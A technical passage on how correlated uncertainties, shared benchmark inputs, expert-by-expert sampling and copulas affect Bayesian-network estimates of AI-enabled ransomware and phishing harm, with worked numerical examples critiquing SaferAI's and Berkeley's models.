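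The number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage per success have no such ceiling, so an estimate of any of them could be several times too low. Modellers often describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A median estimate is then as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. The standard deviation of the logarithm sets the width of the distribution. If it is 1, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between about a fifth of the median and five times the median.

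Suppose that a model multiplies three such factors, each with a log standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between the logarithms of any two is r. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the three logarithms, and its variance is 3 + 6r. The mean of the product is e^(variance/2) times the product of the medians, and the 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × standard deviation) times the product of the medians. For these invented factors, the results as multiples of the product of the medians are:

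| Correlation | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 139 |

The median doesn't change, so a modeller who reports only a typical value will not notice the correlation. The mean increases by a factor of 20 between the first row and the last, and moves from about the 81st percentile of the distribution to the 93rd. According to the regulator's paper that Drouin and colleagues cite, the mean in typical nuclear assessments is between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

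A log standard deviation of 1 is plausible for a misuse model. SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed about some quantities by a factor of more than three. When three independent inputs with this standard deviation are multiplied, the 95th percentile of the product is about 300 times the 5th. SaferAI's range for small-firm ransomware spans a factor of about 200.

The largest figures in the table shouldn't be taken literally, though. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, whereas the supply of criminals is finite and a ransomware attack can't cost a firm much more than the firm is worth. The results also depend on how the inputs are assumed to be correlated in the tails. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, compared ways of generating correlated draws and found that the choice of method can change the output substantially.

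Correlation also makes the simulated mean less precise. The standard error of a simulated mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws. With 100,000 draws, as in SaferAI's ransomware simulation, the standard error in the example above is about 1% of the mean at correlation 0, 6% at 0.5 and 28% at 1. At high correlations the mean comes mostly from a few very large draws, so two runs of the same model can give noticeably different means. Modellers who add correlations should check that the mean is stable across runs before they interpret it.

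### Adding up scenarios

To get a total, the modeller adds the harm from different scenarios. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whatever the correlation between the scenarios. The spread does depend on it:

Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

If n scenarios all have standard deviation s and the correlation between any two is r, this becomes

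Var(total) = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As an invented example, suppose four scenarios each have an expected harm of $100 million a year with a standard deviation of $50 million. The expected total is $400 million. The standard deviation of the total is $100 million if the scenarios are independent, $158 million at a correlation of 0.5 and $200 million at a correlation of 1. When errors are independent, an overestimate in one scenario tends to offset an underestimate in another. Much of that offsetting disappears if all four scenarios rely on one benchmark. SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on the same two benchmarks.

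The mean of the total is reliable only if the mean of each scenario is right. A modeller who ignores the correlation between factors within each scenario will underestimate the harm in each one, and therefore the total.

The modeller also cannot add up the four scenarios' high estimates to get a high estimate for the total. The sum of four 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the total if the scenarios always rise and fall together. If the uncertainties are normally distributed and the correlation is any weaker, the sum is too high. A modeller who adds the percentiles is implicitly assuming perfect dependence, just as one who combines separate simulations is implicitly assuming independence.

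### Shared errors in the uplift

Because uplift is a ratio, an error that affects both the baseline and the estimate with AI partly cancels. In an invented example, a modeller uses a survey's figure of $1 million of damage per attack for both estimates, but the correct figure is $0.5 million. If there are 100 successful attacks in the baseline and 150 with AI, the survey's figure gives a rise in harm from $100 million to $150 million, and the correct figure gives a rise from $50 million to $75 million. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases.

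The increase in dollars, however, falls from $50 million to $25 million when the damage figure is corrected. A modeller who reports the increase in both forms should give each its own uncertainty range.

When the errors overlap only in part, the log standard deviation of the ratio is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × r × σ₁ × σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the log standard deviations of the two estimates and r is the correlation between their logarithms. If both are 1, the ratio has a log standard deviation of 1.41 at correlation 0 and 0.63 at correlation 0.8. In the uncorrelated case, the 90% range for the uplift extends from about a tenth of its median to ten times its median. At a correlation of 0.8, it extends from about a third to three times. Ignoring the correlation also inflates the average uplift, which would be 2.7 times the median instead of 1.2 times.

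In SaferAI's models, errors in the baseline probably carry over to the estimates with AI, because the experts saw the baseline values before they answered. So if the Sophos surveys exaggerate recovery costs, that distorts the uplift less than the total damage.

Errors about the AI do not cancel, because they affect the estimates with AI but not the baseline. Examples are a stale BountyBench score and the result of any test that brings out less ability than the AI has. Reporting uplift instead of total harm therefore removes many errors about criminals and their victims, but does not reduce errors about the AI.

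Because a probability can't exceed 100%, overstating the baseline can also make a model understate uplift. If the model puts the baseline chance of a step at 80%, AI can raise it by a factor of at most 1.25. If the true baseline is 50%, AI could double it.

### When a modeller can ignore correlation

Several researchers have looked for cases where estimating correlations isn't worth the work. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) derived formulas for normal and lognormal quantities that help an analyst judge when a better estimate of the correlation would add little precision.

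In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) added, multiplied and divided pairs of variables with normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. Correlation had little effect on the main part of the resulting distribution unless the correlation and the variances were both large. They thought the choice of distribution shape probably matters more.

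But their results are for two variables, and misuse models multiply more than two. If a model multiplies n lognormal factors that all have log standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the logarithms of any two is r, ignoring the correlation understates the mean by a factor of

e^(r × σ² × n(n − 1)/2)

The term n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n factors, and it grows much faster than n. Suppose σ is a modest 0.3, so that each factor has a 90% chance of being within about 1.6 times its median in either direction, and the correlation is 0.5. The correct mean is then 5% higher than the mean calculated under independence for two factors, 14% higher for three, and 3.5 times as high for eight. SaferAI's ransomware model multiplies about eight uncertain quantities: the number of groups, the attempts per group, five attack steps and the damage. Five of these are probabilities, which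 can't exceed 1, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could easily be too large to ignore.

Nuclear analysts have also worked out when they can leave out the state-of-knowledge correlation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, gives thresholds in EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). They depend on the range factor, which for a lognormal distribution is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and on how much of the total risk comes from combinations of correlated failures. To keep the effect on the mean below 10%, that share has to stay below roughly these values:

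| Range factor | Two correlated failures needed | Three correlated failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | Much less than 1% |

In several plant models EPRI examined, the state-of-knowledge correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. A plant can fail in many ways, and most of them don't involve several parts whose estimates come from the same pooled data. Analysts also collect separate data for important equipment, which breaks up the groups of correlated estimates. Where similar parts have to fail together, common-cause failures tend to contribute more to the risk than this correlation does.

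Misuse models have little of this protection. The ransomware model has one path to harm, and every uncertain factor in it depends on a benchmark score and the same panel of experts, so the share in EPRI's table would be close to 100%. A log standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a range factor of about 5, for which the table's limit is 8% with two correlated factors and 1% with three.

The ransomware model is more like an exception that EPRI points out. In some accidents, several valves that separate the reactor's high-pressure cooling water from weaker pipes rupture at the same time. The risk of such an accident is calculated by multiplying failure probabilities that all come from the same scarce data, so their correlation can have a significant effect.

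## Building the shared input into the model

If the modeller knows what would make several risk factors wrong together, the first thing to try is adding that cause to the model as a common parent node, a variable with arrows to all the factors it affects. In each draw, the computer picks a value for the parent, then picks the factors' values based on it. In the invented three-step attack, the parent would be the AI's ability, and the average chance of success would be the correct 0.26.

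Murray and colleagues give the attacker's skill as an example of a shared cause, since a skilled attacker is better at many steps. They suggest using a copula if the modeller can't identify the cause. A copula specifies how the risk factors vary together, but not why.

A parent node also makes it easy to use new evidence, because a change in the parent updates every factor below it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list this as a main advantage of Bayesian networks over simpler models of cyber risk, which often treat variables as independent. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and need many numbers, which experts struggle to estimate well. Their assessment isn't fully independent, since some of them work at SaferAI or helped write the Berkeley proposal described below.

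### SaferAI's network step by step

SaferAI's ransomware network has two root nodes (nodes with no arrows pointing to them) at the top, one for BountyBench and one for Cybench. Each node's value is the hardest task on that benchmark that the AI can solve. For the best AI of late 2025, Murray and colleagues set the BountyBench node to a task called Paddle and the Cybench node to one called Labyrinth Linguist.

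Each benchmark node has arrows to the five factors that experts estimated from it. The estimate of a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups, depends only on the benchmark level. The estimate of an attack step also depends on success at the previous step:

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means success at step i, and B is the level on the relevant benchmark.

When an attacker can complete a step with either of two techniques, the network combines their probabilities with the rule for alternatives, P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which assumes that the techniques are independent once the benchmark level is known. If two routes share a later step, the modeller must count that step only once. In an invented example, each of two ways into a network works half the time, and encryption afterwards also works half the time. The attack succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Treating the two complete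 routes as independent alternatives would give 0.44, because encryption could then fail on one route and work on the other.

SaferAI fits two kinds of curve to the experts' answers. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, a form of the beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at the expert's best guess m. Its mean is

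(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of groups could be anything from 5 to 45 and is most likely 10 (invented numbers), the mean is 15. Both kinds of curve have an upper limit, so they can't produce the extreme values that a lognormal distribution can.

Each draw of the simulation then has four steps:

1. Take the AI's level from each benchmark node.
2. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
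3. For each factor, draw a value from that expert's curve for that level.
4. Multiply the values to get the annual harm.

### Fixed and uncertain scores

In SaferAI's published results, the benchmark nodes have fixed values. Every draw uses the same values, so these nodes can't make the factors that depend on them vary together. The arrows from BountyBench therefore add no correlation within the results for a single AI system. They matter when someone compares two systems, because a change in the BountyBench level alters all five factors.

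The modeller can give the node a distribution instead. In this invented example, the AI's level affects both the number of groups and the chance that a group manages to spread through a victim's network:

| AI level | Chance of this level | Groups | Chance of spreading | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Middle | 50% | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| High | 25% | 30 | 80% | 24 |

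The model gives 6 successes when the node is fixed at the middle level. When the node follows its distribution, the average is 9.5, mostly because the high level raises it.

SaferAI's network would not give this result, because it takes the number of groups from BountyBench and the chance of spreading from Cybench. If the modeller gave each benchmark's root node its own distribution, the computer would draw them independently. The average would be 17.5 groups × 45%, or 7.9 successes, and some draws would combine the weakest level on one benchmark with the strongest on the other. The modeller can prevent this by adding a node for general AI ability with arrows to both benchmarks.

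Murray and colleagues mention that a distribution over levels can express uncertainty about how capable an AI is or represent attackers who use different AI systems. The two uses give the same average but different ranges. If nobody knows the AI's level, the number of successes in the example could be 2, 6 or 24. If a quarter of potential attackers are known to use the weak system, half the middle one and a quarter the strong one, the expected number is a single figure, 9.5. A modeller who treats a known mix of systems as uncertainty will report a range that is too wide.

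### Is it enough to condition on the previous step?

Murray and colleagues argue that an attack fails if any step fails, so it makes no difference to the overall probability whether experts assume success at all earlier steps or only at the previous one. This isn't true in general. The full rule for three steps is

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂)

The modeller can leave s₁ out of the last term only if knowing the outcome of the first step would not change the probability that the third succeeds, given that the second has succeeded.

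In the three-step attack, the estimate for the third step should take both earlier successes into account. The first step succeeds with probability 0.5, and success there puts the second at 0.68, as before. Success at both steps raises the chance of high ability to 94% and puts the third step at 0.76. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the correct 0.26. An expert who assumes only that the second step succeeded has less evidence of high ability and will put the third step at 0.68 again, which gives a product of 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.231.

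The gap grows with the length of the attack:

| Steps | Each step on its own | Given the previous step | Given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.231 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.054 |

SaferAI's method is exact if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attacker succeeded at every step before it too. Many experts probably read it this way. But Murray and colleagues say that the list of steps needn't follow the order of a real attack, and that an attacker may use the same tactic several times. An expert could reasonably assume success at one step on such a list without assuming success at the others. It would be safer to ask experts to assume that the attacker has succeeded at every earlier step on the list, and this requires no extra estimates.

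Murray and colleagues also point out that conditioning on the benchmark accounts for some of the dependence between steps. This is right to the extent that the score reveals the AI's ability. If the score revealed that ability exactly, the steps in the example would be independent given the score.

The modeller also has to know what an expert's answer means. The figures 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 already average over the two possible abilities, so the modeller can multiply them. Adding a common parent to these figures would count the same uncertainty twice. Another expert might give a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for every step, meaning that the true success rate is at one end or the other and nobody knows which. The modeller then has to draw all three values together, because drawing them separately gives an average product of 0.125, which is too low. SaferAI asks for ranges that express uncertainty about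 the true rate, so its experts' answers should be closer to the second kind, but some experts may mix the two.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

SaferAI's simulation takes all the values in a draw from the same expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives each of two attack steps a probability of 0.3 and another gives each 0.7. Taking both values from the same expert gives products of 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.29. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each step, half of the draws would combine 0.3 with 0.7, a view that neither expert holds, and the average would be 0.25.

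The rule preserves any pattern in the experts' disagreement. Here, the expert who is more impressed by AI gives higher estimates for both steps. If one expert had estimated 0.3 and 0.7 and the other 0.7 and 0.3, drawing by expert would give 0.21, lower than the 0.25 from mixing their estimates.

A single expert can greatly affect the average. Suppose eight of nine experts expect no uplift, while the ninth thinks AI will triple each of four factors. One draw in nine then has 81 times the baseline harm, and the average uplift is 9.9. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of 2.2. Something similar may have happened with SaferAI's human experts, whose average total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. The 9.9 is the correct average of the nine opinions, but it comes almost entirely from one person, so modellers should report each expert's result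 as well as the average.

Drawing by expert captures only part of the correlation, because the computer still draws each factor separately from the chosen expert's curves. Suppose the first expert is unsure about 0.3 and thinks the true chance for both steps is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how well benchmark skills carry over to real networks. The second expert has the same doubt and thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. For each expert, how well the skills carry over affects both steps in the same way. The average product should then be 0.33, but SaferAI's procedure would still give 0.29.

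In general, when the computer picks experts at random, the covariance between two factors has two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = covariance of the experts' averages + average covariance within experts

In the example, each part is 0.04, and together they account for the difference between 0.25 and 0.33. Drawing by expert includes the first part and sets the second to zero.

The first part is probably also too small for the eight scenarios that only simulated experts estimated. All five roles ran on one language model and probably share its mistakes, so there is little disagreement for the rule to preserve.

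An expert can also be overconfident about every factor. Murray and colleagues checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert who never widens a range when others disagree may well give ranges that are too narrow throughout, although a guess far from the average isn't necessarily wrong.

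### A node for real-world ability

Drawing by expert leaves out uncertainty about the AI's ability in the real world. An AI that solves security puzzles might do much better or much worse in a company's network than its score suggests, and either would affect most of the attack. The modeller can represent this uncertainty with a node for real-world ability between the benchmarks and the risk factors.

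The version that takes the least work uses SaferAI's existing estimates. Suppose an AI's score puts it at the third of five levels. The modeller might assume a 50% chance that its real-world ability matches the third level, and a 25% chance each for the second and fourth. Each draw picks one of these levels and uses that level's estimates for all the factors. This adds only a few probabilities to the model. However, the experts' ranges may already include doubt about what the score means, so the modeller should ask them to assume that the AI really has the ability described. The experts can only do this if the levels have a definition outside the benchmark, such as being able to break into a typical small firm without human help.

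In a fuller version, arrows lead from real-world ability to each benchmark as well as to each factor, because an AI's ability affects both its score and its usefulness to attackers. The modeller enters the scores, and the network works out how likely each level of ability is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high and low ability are equally likely before testing, and that an AI gets a low score 20% of the time if its ability is high and 80% of the time if it is low. After a low score, there is still a 20% chance that its ability is high. The three-step attack then succeeds with probability

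0.2 × 0.512 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.109

Averaging each step separately gives 0.32 per step and 0.033 for the attack, less than a third of the right answer. Knowing the score doesn't remove the dependence, because the ability is still uncertain.

This design also lets several benchmarks inform one factor. If a second benchmark of the same quality also gives a low score, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of high ability falls to 6% and the attack's chance of success to 0.038. But if the second benchmark tests the same narrow skills and would always give the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the chance of success should stay at 0.109. The network will treat the benchmarks' errors as independent unless the modeller adds another node for what they share, such as knowledge of software flaws.

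Murray and colleagues plan to explore models of this kind, in which a variable that nobody measures directly combines evidence from several benchmarks. The alternative is to ask experts about every combination of scores. For ten factors, five levels of ability and five possible scores on each benchmark, each expert would have to give this many estimates:

| Design | Two benchmarks | Three benchmarks |
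|---|---|---|
| One benchmark per factor | 50 | 50 |
| Every combination of scores | 250 | 1,250 |
| Real-world ability node | 50 + 44 | 50 + 64 |

The 44 additional numbers are 4 probabilities for the levels of ability and 20 for each of the two benchmarks, which give the chance of each score at each level. (Each set of five probabilities needs only four numbers because the five sum to 1.) All 44 are single values without ranges. They describe the AI instead of the attack, so the modeller could use them in all nine scenarios. Using a single ability node for all nine would also correlate the scenarios' errors when the modeller adds up the total risk.

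An ability node also lets the model calculate how likely one attack step is given success at another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't do this because it doesn't contain enough information. If investigators found that criminals with AI were getting into networks more often than expected, the estimate for encryption would rise with an ability node but stay the same without one. The three-step attack showed the same effect, with success at the first step raising the estimate for the second.

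### More success may attract more attackers

Some factors affect each other directly. If ransomware attacks succeed more often, they become more profitable, and more criminals may take them up. Murray and colleagues say they don't measure the covariance between the chance of success and the number of actors, although one would expect it to be positive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 groups attack if 5% of attempts succeed, 30 groups attack if 15% do, and the two cases are equally likely. With one attempt per group, the expected number of successes is 2.5. A model without an arrow from the success rate to the number of groups multiplies the averages, 20 groups and 10%, and gives 2.

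The experts' estimates may already include part of this effect. SaferAI told them to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated criminals, so their average number of groups could be about right. But the simulation doesn't link the number of groups to the chance of success within each draw. A draw with an unusually high chance of success should also tend to have more groups than usual.

To add the arrow, the modeller could ask experts for the number of groups at three different chances of success for each of the five AI levels. This takes 15 estimates instead of 5, or 60 instead of 50 for the whole ransomware model. A cheaper way is to assume a formula:

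number of groups = N₀ × (P / P₀)^e

The number of criminal groups can be modelled as N = N₀(P/P₀)^e, where P is the chance that an attack succeeds, P₀ is a reference value of P, N₀ is the number of groups at that value, and e sets how strongly criminals respond to a change in P. With e = 0 they don't respond, and with e = 1 the number of groups doubles when the chance of success doubles. If AI makes attacks 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks rises by a factor of 1.5 when e = 0, 1.84 when e = 0.5 and 2.25 when e = 1. This method needs only one extra estimate from each expert, though the formula may describe criminals' behaviour poorly. The modeller must also ask for N₀ with the chance of success held at P₀, or the experts will include the response in N₀ and it will be counted twice.

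A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so the modeller can't add an arrow for every apparent connection. For example, more attacks may lead firms to improve their defences, which lowers the chance that attacks succeed. To include this feedback, the modeller would need separate nodes for this year and next year. SaferAI's model covers a single year and leaves out most of the defenders' response, because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

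SaferAI's all-or-nothing steps also can't represent the link created when an intruder gets in but leaves traces, which may affect later steps and the cost of recovery. The modeller could include this link by splitting success into clean and noisy success. Experts would then need to estimate the share of successes that are noisy and assess the next step separately for each kind, which raises the number of estimates for that step from 5 to 10. The split is worth making where noise makes a large difference, but making it at every step would take a lot of expert time.

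### The Berkeley phishing network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes a different kind of network. It is meant to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold, the point at which its risks become intolerable. In the paper's phishing example, the nodes include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the deceptive message, the type of attacker, the rate at which defences detect phishing and the speed at which defenders adapt. One version of the network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

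Each node has a few possible states, and arrows show which nodes influence which. For instance, the probability that an employee opens the email depends on both the AI's writing and the company's email filter. Defences are therefore part of the network, whereas SaferAI's model includes them mainly through the experts' estimates of each step. Jackson and colleagues also want to work backwards through the network from an outcome to its most likely causes. SaferAI's network can't do this in general.

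SaferAI makes the benchmark score a node, so the diagram shows which factors depend on it. The Berkeley proposal instead uses evaluations as evidence for setting the probabilities inside the nodes, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI misbehave), reports on criminal activity, historical data and expert opinion. Two nodes can then depend on the same test without any arrow to show it. For example, Jackson and colleagues list standardised benchmarks as evidence both for how well AI writes convincing content and for how well it selects and targets victims. If the same benchmark informs both nodes and understates the AI's ability, both will be wrong.

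A single study can also inform estimates of both attack and defence. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on links in 54% of phishing emails produced by an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms. A modeller could use the click rate to estimate the credibility of the message and Claude's result to estimate the detection rate. But if real attackers write better emails than those in the study, the click rate is probably too low and the detection rate too high, and both errors understate the risk.

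The Berkeley proposal can also lose information about expert opinion, because Jackson and colleagues combine the experts' views on each uncertain quantity into a single distribution before putting it into the network. The combined distributions don't show which expert gave which answers, so the network can't draw one expert's answers together. In the earlier example with two experts, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.29 unless the modeller added a parent node to restore the connection between each expert's answers.

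One proposed way to update an expert's estimate when data become available is to treat it as if it came from a certain number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert's estimate of 30% counts as 10 cases, 3 of them successes. If new reports then describe 20 attacks, 10 of them successful, the updated estimate is 13 out of 30, or 43%. This works well if the reports are new to the expert. If the expert based the original estimate on the same attacks, the model counts them twice.

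So far, Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks, and they say there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. SaferAI has the same difficulty and relies on its experts to make the conversion. A modeller could combine the two designs by using the Berkeley network's nodes for defenders, keeping each benchmark as a visible node, and drawing all values from one expert at a time.

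## Setting correlations when the cause is not modelled

A modeller may have good reason to think that the errors in two risk factors are correlated but be unable to build a parent node for them. In the ransomware model, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery both depend on how big the victims are, how good their backups are, how many have insurance, and how accurately they answered the surveys. None of these causes dominates, and nobody has enough data to give each its own node. The modeller can instead specify directly how the two factors vary together.

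### Rank correlation and copulas

The ordinary correlation can understate how closely two skewed quantities are related. If two lognormal factors have log standard deviations of 1 and 2, their correlation can't exceed 0.67, even if one always rises with the other. Rank correlation avoids this problem. The modeller replaces each value with its position when sorted from smallest to largest, then calculates the correlation between the positions. The result is 1 if the two factors always rise together, and it stays the same if the modeller switches from dollars to the logarithm of dollars.

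A copula uses the same idea to describe the whole joint distribution. Any value of a factor can be expressed as a percentile of that factor's own distribution, and the copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. For two factors X and Y,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

where C is the copula. The modeller can therefore keep the curves that experts gave for each factor and choose C separately. The choice changes how likely each combination of values is, but not the distribution of any single factor.

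The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern from the normal distribution. For two factors, each draw has three steps:

1. Draw two independent standard normal values, z₁ and e, and set z₂ = r × z₁ + √(1 − r²) × e. The correlation between z₁ and z₂ is then r.
2. Convert z₁ and z₂ to percentiles of the normal distribution.
3. Take the value at that percentile from each factor's own distribution.

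Suppose r is 0.5 and the computer draws z₁ = 1 and e = 0.4, which makes z₂ about 0.85. These are the 84th and 80th percentiles. If the 84th percentile for the number of groups is 21 and the 80th for the chance of initial access is 45% (invented numbers), the draw uses those two values. The rank correlation of the factors will be below r by at most 0.02.

A copula can supply the correlation that SaferAI's simulation leaves out. The simulation would still pick one expert per draw, but it would then draw correlated percentiles and look up the matching values on that expert's curves, instead of drawing each factor independently. In the earlier example of two experts who were each unsure how well benchmark skills carry over, SaferAI's procedure gave 0.29 and the right answer was 0.33. A Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 would give 0.30, and one with r = 1 would give 0.33.

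A simple alternative, which Iman and Conover published in 1982, is to reorder values that the simulation has already drawn. The modeller makes a second table of normal values with the desired correlations, then rearranges each factor's values so that they have the same order as the corresponding column of that table. Here is an invented example with five draws:

| Groups | Success rate as drawn | Success rate after reordering |
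|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 14 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 6% | 6% |
| 28 | 2% | 10% |
| 40 | 8% | 8% |

Reordering leaves the five success rates unchanged but raises their rank correlation with the number of groups from 0 to 0.8. With one attempt per group, the average number of successes rises from 1.35 to 1.58. In a model like SaferAI's, the modeller should reorder each expert's draws separately, because reordering the full list would combine one expert's number of groups with another's success rate.

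### How often extremes occur together

Two copulas can have the same correlation and still differ in how often both factors take extreme values. With a Gaussian copula, the link between the factors fades towards the extremes. A t copula, which is based on Student's t distribution, keeps some of that link. To draw from it, the computer generates correlated normal values as before and divides all of them by the same random number. When that number is small, every factor in the draw moves towards an extreme. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes this happen more often.

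The table gives the chance that one factor is in the top part of its range when another is, for a correlation of 0.5:

| Part of the range | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

Suppose a misuse scenario becomes catastrophic only if the number of actors and the damage per success are both in their top 1%. The probability of this is 1 in 10,000 if the factors are independent, about 1 in 780 with the Gaussian copula and about 1 in 350 with the t copula. The gap between the two copulas widens if more factors have to be extreme at once. The choice of copula probably matters less for SaferAI's estimates of average annual harm, because its curves have upper limits.

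The t copula suits a modeller who worries that the whole analysis could be badly wrong in some way nobody has thought of. However, it also makes extremely low values occur together more often, which the modeller may have no reason to expect. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, criticise analysts for choosing a type of copula without justification. Their example is the Gaussian copula, which was widely used in finance before the 2008 crash.

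### How many numbers the experts have to give

Ten risk factors form 45 pairs, so a full set of correlations requires 45 numbers. These would be in addition to the 50 estimates that each of SaferAI's experts already gave per round. If the correlations could also differ between the five levels of AI ability, there would be 225.

The 45 correlations also have to be consistent with each other. If the correlation between factors A and B is 0.9 and the correlation between B and C is 0.9, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, so an expert who answers 0.5 has given an impossible combination. With ten factors, such contradictions are hard to spot by eye. Software can shift the numbers to a nearby consistent set, but as Werner and colleagues point out, the experts may not agree with the adjusted values.

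One way to reduce the work is to assume a single shared factor, m, that has no particular meaning. The normal value for risk factor i is then

zᵢ = aᵢ × m + √(1 − aᵢ²) × eᵢ

where eᵢ is independent noise and aᵢ is the loading, the correlation between zᵢ and m. The correlation between any two risk factors is the product of their loadings. This takes ten numbers, and they can't contradict each other. For example, a modeller might choose loadings of 0.8 for initial access, 0.6 for the number of groups and 0.2 for the size of the ransom, which barely changed with AI ability in the simulated experts' estimates. The correlations would be 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If all ten loadings are equal, a single number is enough, and a loading of 0.71 gives every pair a correlation of 0.5.

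A single shared factor can't represent two separate clusters of inputs. If the modeller thinks that inputs estimated from the same benchmark have more in common, two correlation values are enough, such as 0.5 for pairs that share a benchmark and 0.3 for all other pairs.

Experts can also draw a network and give a number only for each arrow. They did this for floods in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025). The software calculates the correlations for all the other pairs. If several arrows point to a variable, the first number is an ordinary rank correlation, and each later one is the correlation that remains when the variables at the start of the earlier arrows are held fixed. Any values between −1 and 1 are then consistent with each other. A network that links ten factors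 with as few arrows as possible needs nine numbers.

| Approach for ten factors | Numbers per expert |
|---|---|
| A correlation for every pair | 45 |
| One shared factor with separate loadings | 10 |
| A network with the fewest possible arrows | 9 |
| Same benchmark or different benchmark | 2 |
| One correlation for all pairs | 1 |

The shorter methods rely on stronger assumptions, but leaving correlations out is also an assumption, because it sets all 45 pairwise correlations to zero.

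### Asking an expert for a correlation

Few security specialists think in correlations, but they can answer a question like this one: "If the number of actors proved to be above your median, how likely is it that the success rate would be above your median too?" An answer of 50% means that the two are unrelated. If the answer is p and the copula is Gaussian, the correlation is

r = sin(π × (p − 1/2))

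where the angle is in radians. An answer of two in three gives a correlation of 0.5. Going the other way, p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Answer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 67% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Small differences in the expert's answer can change the model's mean substantially. If an expert can't tell 60% from 70%, the correlation could be between about 0.3 and 0.6. In the earlier example of three lognormal factors, the mean could then be between 11 and 26 times the median.

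The question should also tell the expert to assume that the AI's benchmark score is known, because the model already includes the effect of a higher score. The same goes for any other cause that has a node or an arrow in the model. For instance, if the model has an arrow from the success rate to the number of groups, and the expert answers 70% because success attracts criminals, the simulation will count that effect twice.

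The modeller can't use the median question to choose between a Gaussian and a t copula, because the formula is the same for both. To make that choice possible, the expert has to judge how often extremes occur together. Werner and colleagues describe a method by Arbenz and Canestraro (2012) that splits this judgement into smaller ones. The expert lists the possible reasons for an extreme value of the first factor, then estimates how likely each reason would be if that value occurred and how likely each is to make the second factor extreme too.

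Suppose an expert sees two possible reasons why the number of criminal groups might be very large. In this invented example, there is a 60% chance that the reason would be AI being much more capable than its test scores suggest, and a 40% chance that it would be a collapse in police work. The success rate would be extreme 40% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. If the number of groups is extreme, the chance that the success rate is also extreme is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 26%. The actuaries who tried this method found it easy. But if one reason accounts for nearly all of the total, as AI capability does here, the modeller has probably found a parent node and no longer needs a copula.

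### How well experts judge dependence

Research on this gives mixed results. A review by Werner and colleagues describes an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) in which business students judged relationships such as that between height and weight. Conditional questions, described above, ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Asking for the probability that both quantities fall in a given range was the least accurate method. The students did better when they stated a correlation directly. However, other researchers cited in the review consider direct estimates unreliable, and one study concluded that even trained statisticians find them difficult.

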